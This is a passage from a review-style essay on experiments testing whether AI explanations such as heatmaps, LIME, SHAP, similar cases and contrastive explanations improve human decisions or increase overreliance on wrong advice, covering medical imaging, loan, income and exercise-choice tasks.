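Müller distinguishes tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer or finding its faults, from tasks about the image, such as identifying a bird. Of the 68 studies reviewed, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these 47, 55% reported a benefit, 30% reported harm and 70% reported no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study could report different effects under different conditions. They are only a rough guide, since the review set no minimum quality standard and only about half of the studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

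The evidence that saliency maps help people was most consistent for detecting bias. People who saw the maps were more likely to notice that a network relied on something irrelevant, and less likely to recommend a biased network for sale. Professional developers also said in interviews that the maps helped them spot unreasonable behaviour in networks. But some stopped looking after finding one apparent problem. A few striking examples also don't show how much of the data a fault affects.

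Saliency maps also worked well as teaching aids. In two studies, people who saw the relevant regions as feedback while learning to tell very similar categories apart did better on a later test. This is promising for hospitals that train junior staff, although it differs from showing a heatmap with each live recommendation.

The maps rarely helped laypeople or experts with classification itself. In one experiment, people estimated someone's age from a photograph. A heatmap can draw attention to wrinkles, but it doesn't show how many years they add. In another experiment, some medical experts who saw saliency maps diagnosed disease in normal images.

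The effect also depended on whether the AI was right. In tasks about the AI, saliency maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, which is useful for finding its faults. But they helped in tasks about the image only when the AI was right. This is a serious weakness in a decision aid, because people could have got those cases right by following the AI's advice.

### Clinicians' opinions and decisions

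*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews 51 studies of how clinicians evaluate explanations for medical images. Of these, 37 used feature attributions, mostly heatmaps. Grad-CAM appeared in 20 studies, SHAP in nine, LIME in six, counterfactuals in five and attention maps in two. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 33 of the 51 studies. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk, partly because they counted a small sample as a source of bias.

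Clinicians generally like explanations. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it, and 25 of another 33 studies reported better understanding. These results often rest on clinicians' own ratings, which can be misleading. When 27 ophthalmologists rated their understanding of different AI displays, they often overestimated it.

The review reports almost as good results for decisions, with improvements in 23 of 34 studies, but it accepts comparisons with doctors who had no AI at all. In one study it cites as an improvement, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The review counts the 6-point gain as a success for explanations, although the prediction accounted for 5.2 points and the heatmap added only 0.8, a difference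 that was not statistically significant.

With 875 readings in each condition, 0.8 points is a net gain of seven correct diagnoses. Of the changes that surgeons made because of the heatmap, 31% were wrong. If every change either corrected a wrong diagnosis or replaced a right one with a wrong one, the surgeons made only about 18 changes, of which about 12 helped and 6 did harm. They always saw the heatmap last, so the measured gain would also include any benefit from looking at the scan again.

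Several other studies in the review isolate the heatmap's effect reasonably well. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate with saliency maps than with predictions alone. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding the tumour's location and then a more detailed display to the simplest version of the AI's advice made diagnoses less accurate and the system harder to understand.

In an emergency department, 45 doctors received an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while diagnosing COVID-19 from real patients' chest X-rays. They didn't change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. Doctors with a patient in front of them have symptoms and test results to consider, so they may have less use for an AI's opinion than doctors in an experiment. But another study in clinical practice, at three medical centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis.

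Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment, which they left out of their main analysis because people had drawn the explanations by hand. In 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce overreliance on wrong advice, with or without numerical details. Since the explanations were hand-drawn, the result can't be due to faults in Grad-CAM or another algorithm.

Few studies compare the five methods directly. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a survey in which 26 clinicians rated Grad-CAM and LIME on chest X-rays. The clinicians rated the two similarly for clinical relevance and clarity, but generally preferred Grad-CAM because it looked more coherent and showed more detail. These results are evidence of how plausible the explanations seemed to the clinicians, only eight of whom were radiologists.

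### Similar cases and clinical concepts

Ud Din and colleagues consider example-based and concept-based explanations more promising. Example-based explanations show similar cases or, in their classification, counterfactual images. Concept-based explanations describe the image in medical terms, for instance by naming an anatomical landmark that the AI has recognised. Both give doctors something to compare with their own reasoning, whereas a heatmap only marks a region of the image.

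Their strongest evidence for examples is an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or another heatmap method. The counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and most of the measures were questionnaires, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether doctors would make better diagnoses.

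Studies with doctors were much smaller. In one, 16 readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases. In another, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which made them more accurate and helped them trust the AI to the right degree.

The review also classifies some evidence in a way that favours these methods. In a study of six clinicians, explanations based on typical examples and medical concepts increased confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this as a weakness of feature attribution, but it is a warning about examples and concepts, and their own table lists the example method separately from attributions. They also report that ten clinicians agreed with 86% of an AI's predictions whatever the explanation, even though some predictions were deliberately wrong. This appears to be a study that Haas and colleagues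 describe as using tables of patient data, in which case it isn't evidence about images.

The largest study of concept-based explanations involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who found explanations of ultrasound images useful about three quarters of the time. Studies of prostate MRI suggest that concepts may help more than feature attributions. Two studies, each with ten radiologists, found no benefit from feature attributions, partly because the highlighting was in the wrong place, while seven radiologists in a third study scored scans more accurately with concepts. But the studies differed in other ways, and a direct comparison would need to assign similar radiologists to both kinds of explanation.

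One comparison outside radiology found hardly any difference between examples and attributions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* divided 121 people into three groups, all with AI advice. The group that also saw figures on the AI's performance detected 62% of infections, compared with 60% for the group that saw feature contributions and 62% for the group that saw examples. The improvement in the title is relative to a standard clinical rule, which led to the detection of only 10%. With about 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of 10 percentage points between the displays.

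### Heatmaps before the diagnosis

A designer might show the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis, so that people examine the image without knowing the AI's answer. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested this sequence with 40 radiographers and 54 students in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Each person could examine up to three patients' X-rays of the arm or hand. They gave an opinion on each image, then answered again after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap. Later, they saw the AI's diagnosis for the whole examination, with its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

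On examinations showing a fracture or another abnormality, participants' average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the diagnosis. These averages give students and radiographers equal weight. The heatmap lowered accuracy more among students, from 63.3% to 50.7%, than among radiographers, from 68.4% to 64.5%.

A heatmap shown without the AI's diagnosis is easy to misread. A bright area may show where the AI detected a fracture, or the part of the bone it relied on to classify the image as normal. Someone who sees nothing wrong there may wrongly conclude that the whole image is normal.

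The later rise in accuracy is harder to interpret because participants looked at all the images of an examination again before they saw the AI's diagnosis, and an abnormality that is invisible from one angle may be obvious from another. Everyone saw the heatmaps before the diagnosis, so the study can't show whether the heatmaps made the final decisions better or worse. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% at the start to 57.5% at the end.

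The conditions were also unlike those in a hospital. About 43% of participants used a mobile phone, and overall accuracy before any AI support was only 52%. The drop after the heatmaps was statistically significant, but it came from nine abnormal examinations. This result is a reason to be careful about showing a heatmap before the verdict, but not proof that doing so is generally harmful.

### A heatmap as a pointer

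Heatmaps help most in tasks where the main difficulty is finding something. A factory inspector may overlook a fine scratch but recognise it immediately when someone points to it. Suppose an inspector notices the scratch on 80% of scratched parts and rejects 95% of those, which is 76% of all scratched parts. If a heatmap marks 90% of the scratches, and its misses are independent of the inspector's, only 2% escape both. The inspector can then reject about 93% of scratched parts.

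Highlighting the mole with the same heatmap would do little to help a dermatologist who judges, say, 75% of moles correctly, because the dermatologist can already see the mole and the hard part is deciding whether it is cancer.

Some evidence from radiology supports this use. Haas and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists who saw an AI's heatmaps made more accurate diagnoses than those whose AI gave no explanation. A chest X-ray contains many places where a small abnormality could be, and a heatmap lets the radiologist check the suspicious area directly. But the radiologists with heatmaps overruled the AI less often when it was wrong, so the overall gain in accuracy came with more overreliance.

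Müller reports a similar benefit in chess, where one type of saliency map helped experienced players choose moves, apparently because it directed them to the right pieces. Two other types made their play worse. When a map left out an important piece, players tended to overlook that piece, so saliency maps can cause the mistakes they are meant to prevent, particularly if people stop searching outside the highlighted area.

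Like highlighted text, a marked region of an image can be useful without being faithful to the model, but it has to be in the right place. If a hospital mainly wants help finding abnormalities, a program trained to locate them may work better than a heatmap that explains a classifier. Grad-CAM marks very small targets poorly because its grid is coarse.

### A near-perfect result for lung scans

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists judged 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read the images about 25% faster.

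The order alone could explain part of both improvements, since the radiologists were seeing each image for the second time when they had the heatmaps. The study also lacks a condition in which radiologists saw only the AI's classification. The model correctly classified 905 of the 912 images in its test set (99.2%), and these were apparently the same images. If the heatmaps showed whether the model had found cancer, a radiologist could have come close to 99.9% by adopting its classifications, without learning anything from the highlighted regions.

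The 912 test images came from only 24 patients, an average of 38 each. The increase in accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% means that wrong answers per radiologist fell from about 30 to about one. That difference of about 29 images is smaller than the average number from one patient, so a radiologist could have made the whole improvement by changing their mind about a single patient.

The heatmaps failed mostly by missing nodules smaller than 3 millimetres or faint ones near the edge of the lung. There were only about three to five such cases, but radiologists would most need help finding these nodules.

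A fairer test would show each radiologist the AI's prediction alone for some patients and with a heatmap for others, in random order, and would count correct diagnoses per patient. But with only 24 patients, even that design could detect only a very large benefit.

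## Why people follow wrong advice that comes with an explanation, and what reduces it

In one of the chest X-ray experiments, heatmaps made radiologists more accurate overall but less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. This trade-off is easy to miss when the AI is much better than its users, as it was at spotting fake hotel reviews. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good.

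### When people and the AI are equally good

More than 1,500 people took part online. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive, some did the same with book reviews, and some answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. Participants who judged reviews earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by accepting every AI recommendation.

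Each group had about 100 people. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the others also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted words for either the recommended answer only or both answers, and one group saw phrases a researcher had picked by hand. For the LSAT, the explanations were short arguments prepared by a researcher, because no program produced reasonable ones.

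Every group with AI support was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's recommendation and confidence. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted words for the recommended answer. Based on the spread of people's scores, the 95% interval for the effect of highlighting is roughly −2.5 to +0.5 percentage points, so any benefit from LIME was probably small.

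Explaining the AI's recommended answer generally made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, as in the earlier example of 100 loan applications.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlighting that explained its answer did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got these reviews right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on it less. In a sample of comments, 30% of participants who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered LSAT questions.

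### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. This would explain why even random highlighting made people follow the AI more often in Lai and Tan's experiment.

A more convincing explanation doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, possibly because it also makes a wrong answer harder to reject. Bansal and colleagues compared LIME's highlighting with phrases picked by hand. On beer reviews, 53% of people found the handpicked phrases useful, compared with 38% for LIME's words, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

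### The effort of checking

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe work by Vasconcelos and colleagues which found that people weigh the effort of studying an explanation against simply deferring to the AI. Let $a$ be the share of cases that the AI gets right, $q$ the chance that studying an explanation reveals a mistake, $v$ the value of correcting one and $c$ the cost of studying each explanation. Checking is then worthwhile if

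$$(1-a)\,q\,v > c.$$

Suppose a loan officer spends 30 seconds on each explanation and catches half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right in 80% of cases, the officer finds 10 mistakes by reading 100 explanations in 50 minutes, or one every five minutes. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, finding each mistake takes 20 minutes. The officer therefore has less reason to check a more accurate AI, and hardly any reason if the explanations rarely help reveal its mistakes.

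Participants' comments in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues are consistent with this. About 42% of those shown explanations said they had used them, but only 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Hardly anyone did so on the LSAT questions, where checking an argument takes longer than glancing at highlighted words.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, also found that people read explanations selectively. They analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. In each of 15 cases, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then decided again. Depending on their group, they saw either no explanation, highlighting in the table of student data, a bar chart, or a written description of how much each feature mattered.

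Some participants received an explanation containing a hidden instruction to choose the opposite of the AI's answer, and 87% of them missed it. They had little reason to read further, because the case was the easiest of the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across all cases, people took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

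People can spend longer on an explanation and still fail to tell right advice from wrong, so lack of effort is not the whole problem. People took about four times as long with written explanations as with none, yet those without experience of AI were still easy to mislead. When the AI's answer differed from their first answer, this group switched to it 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% of the time if it was wrong. People with AI experience who read the same kind of text switched 51.1% and 36.9% of the time, respectively.

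Bar charts misled experienced people more than text did. Experienced people who saw bar charts switched to the AI's answer 53.0% of the time when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. So turning SHAP scores into prose may be especially risky for beginners, but leaving them as a chart doesn't solve the problem. These percentages come from small subgroups, and Spillner and colleagues did not test the differences between them.

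In Spillner and colleagues' study, text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 compared with no explanation, among people without AI experience (95% interval 2.0 to 21.7). Spillner and colleagues describe this as being 6.5 times as likely to switch, but a 40% chance of switching would rise to about 81%, which is only twice as likely. For people with AI experience, the odds ratio is about 1.8.

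The groups with text and bar charts also took part in a later round with a different AI, which may partly explain why they were more willing to switch. In the earlier round, the researchers chose the AI's answers themselves, then produced feature scores to match. A fairer test would be to randomly assign people to see the same recommendations with text, a chart or no explanation.

### Giving people something to check the advice against

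Even a careful reader may be unable to tell from an explanation whether the advice is right. To judge the advice, the reader, like the doctor in the flu example, needs to know how the features should affect the prediction as well as how the model used them.

Chen and colleagues compared LIME scores with another kind of explanation, which shows people similar cases along with the AI's predictions and the correct answers for those cases. They asked 26 people to predict either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions matched an online biography. Participants first answered 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with the AI's prediction, plus LIME scores for half of them and two similar cases for each of the others. They talked through their reasoning during this second round.

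The AI was right on 10 of each person's 16 cases. The table shows the number of correct answers for both tasks combined.

| | With LIME | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (78 answers): correct alone | 31 | 38 |
| AI wrong: correct with the AI | 16 | 34 |
| AI right (130 answers): correct alone | 95 | 88 |
| AI right: correct with the AI | 114 | 114 |

People gave twice as many correct answers with similar cases as with LIME when the AI was wrong, and did equally well with both when it was right. Their overall accuracy with similar cases was about 71% on both tasks, higher than that of people alone or the AI alone (62.5%).

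Most of this advantage came from the 23 cases in which the AI had been wrong about both similar examples. Its advice on the current case was also wrong in all 23, and participants answered 20 of them correctly. In the other 55 cases of wrong advice with examples, they were right only 14 times, or 25%, not much better than the 21% with LIME. The examples seem to have helped mainly by warning participants that the AI had been wrong about similar people.

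LIME can't give that warning because its scores contain no information about past outcomes. A bank could show a loan officer how the model's advice turned out for similar past applicants, though it wouldn't know the outcomes for applicants it refused.

In the think-aloud recordings, people seemed to override the AI mainly because they had a strong opinion about the answer, disagreed with how the AI had used a feature, or noticed signs that its prediction was unreliable. LIME could interfere with forming a strong opinion. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less", and another skimmed the highlighted words instead of reading the biography. In 10 biography cases, people who saw LIME scores gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. In four of those cases, they followed the AI even though they disagreed with the explanation.

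The experiment was exploratory, and many participants were experienced with machine learning, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. It also had no condition in which people saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so it cannot show whether LIME made overreliance worse. The drop from 31 correct answers to 16 with LIME may be due to the wrong advice itself.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

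Cognitive forcing means designing a decision aid so that people have to think before they can accept its advice, for example by asking for their answer before showing the AI's. Spillner and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that compared three cognitive forcing designs with showing the advice and explanation straight away. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people liked it less.

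Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer may also make them cling to their own. In the experiment on university students, the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 48% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so the 48% figure doesn't measure how much underreliance the procedure caused. Designers should still measure underreliance as well as overreliance.

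The extra step also takes time, which is harder to justify when the AI is rarely wrong. A bank could reserve it for large loans, or for the kinds of cases the model has often gotten wrong. This would save staff time, but officers would get no protection from wrong advice on the other cases.

### Presenting the case for another answer

Giving people reasons for an alternative answer can also reduce overreliance. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations that highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low and only for its own answer when confidence was high. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but they were not significantly more accurate than with confidence scores alone. They still had to work out the right answer themselves, and they got no warning about the AI's high-confidence mistakes.

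In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) compared the AI's answer with the one a user was likely to have in mind. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for choosing one answer over another for the same case, whereas a counterfactual changes the case. The two can look very similar when only two answers are possible.

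Participants chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates, while a separate model trained on laypeople's choices predicted that many people would choose resistance training. The contrastive explanation therefore focused on flexibility, where pilates was better than resistance training. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and that Natalie could do it indoors in a group.

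The language model GPT-4 wrote the text of both kinds of explanation. For the contrastive ones, it received the two exercises and a list of their differences, so it had less freedom to invent reasons. A researcher checked the texts and found that GPT-4 sometimes confused the characters' indoor and outdoor preferences but made no other major errors.

The analysis included 628 people, who answered five questions without AI, then 14 with or without AI depending on their group, then another five without it. After adjusting for scores on the first test, people who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right in the final test, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had never had AI support. The advantage over ordinary explanations was statistically significant, but it was less than half a question out of five. The final test came straight after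 the 14 questions, so it is unclear whether the improvement would last.

Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. People followed wrong advice 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. When the AI was wrong, the alternative in the contrastive explanation was an even worse exercise, so a persuasive comparison could lead people to accept the AI's mistake. A comparison that included the correct answer might work better, but a real system can't identify the correct answer when it makes a mistake.

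Another group answered first, then saw an explanation of why the AI's answer was better. They followed wrong advice 59% of the time, so deciding first did not help. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation aimed at a person's own choice was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of thinking independently. This group also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw contrastive explanations from the start.

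No group saw the recommendation without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the overreliance came from the explanations. It does support using contrastive explanations for training. A loan officer who understands the difference between two plausible decisions may judge later applications better, but still needs another way to notice when the advice on the current one is wrong.

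### Showing where the AI is often wrong

A decision aid can also warn people about types of cases where the AI has done badly. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree to find such cases. The main model predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000, and the tree learned which features went with that model's mistakes. Each leaf grouped similar people, so the screen could show the model's accuracy for that group beside its overall accuracy of 80%.

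In the experiment, 272 people each judged 40 cases and learned after each one whether they were right. They were right 79.0% of the time when they saw only the AI's prediction, 81.5% when they also saw its accuracy for similar people, and 82.5% when they saw its confidence instead. The extra information therefore led to about one more correct decision in 40.

Showing accuracy or confidence figures reduced overreliance when low figures correctly warned people about a wrong prediction, but increased it when the figures were misleadingly high. Behzad and colleagues included eight wrong predictions, four with low figures and four with misleadingly high ones. When the figures were low, showing accuracy for similar people reduced the odds of following the wrong advice by about 45%, and showing confidence reduced them by about 39%. When the figures were misleadingly high, showing accuracy raised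 the odds by about 88%, and showing confidence raised them by about 179%.

Across all eight of the AI's mistakes, neither display significantly changed how often people followed its advice. The gain in accuracy must therefore have come largely from people following correct advice more often. Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's accuracy for similar people helped users judge its advice slightly better than showing its confidence did. However, the differences were not significant, and the group shown confidence scores made slightly more correct decisions.

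In practice, the result will depend on how often the figure is low when the AI is wrong. The researchers set it to be low in half of those cases, and a real system may do better or worse. The decision tree predicted the model's mistakes poorly, with 66% accuracy. As with confidence scores, a bank should test any such warning on its own past cases before using it.

### Correcting misreadings in conversation

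People can also go wrong by assuming an explanation contains information that it doesn't. A loan officer makes this mistake by taking the SHAP score for high debt as the number of points an applicant would gain by clearing the debt.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people to study how they misread explanations. They showed participants predictions about applications for a higher credit card limit, along with SHAP scores, counterfactuals and individual conditional expectation curves. These curves show how a prediction changes when one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Participants usually read correctly what an explanation showed. But when they needed information it didn't show, they often made a plausible assumption, for instance by taking the shape of a curve as evidence of how important the feature was.

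Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct the mistake, whether the explanations came from a dashboard or from a chatbot that matched each question to a suitable method. People could get new information and still keep their old misreading. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the current explanation can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why the user's conclusion doesn't follow, then provides an explanation that does answer the question. For the loan officer, it would point out that the SHAP score is an average, then run the model without the debt.

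In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot helped people recognise unsupported conclusions from SHAP scores and from the curves significantly better. The study measured how well people understood explanations, not whether they rejected wrong advice.
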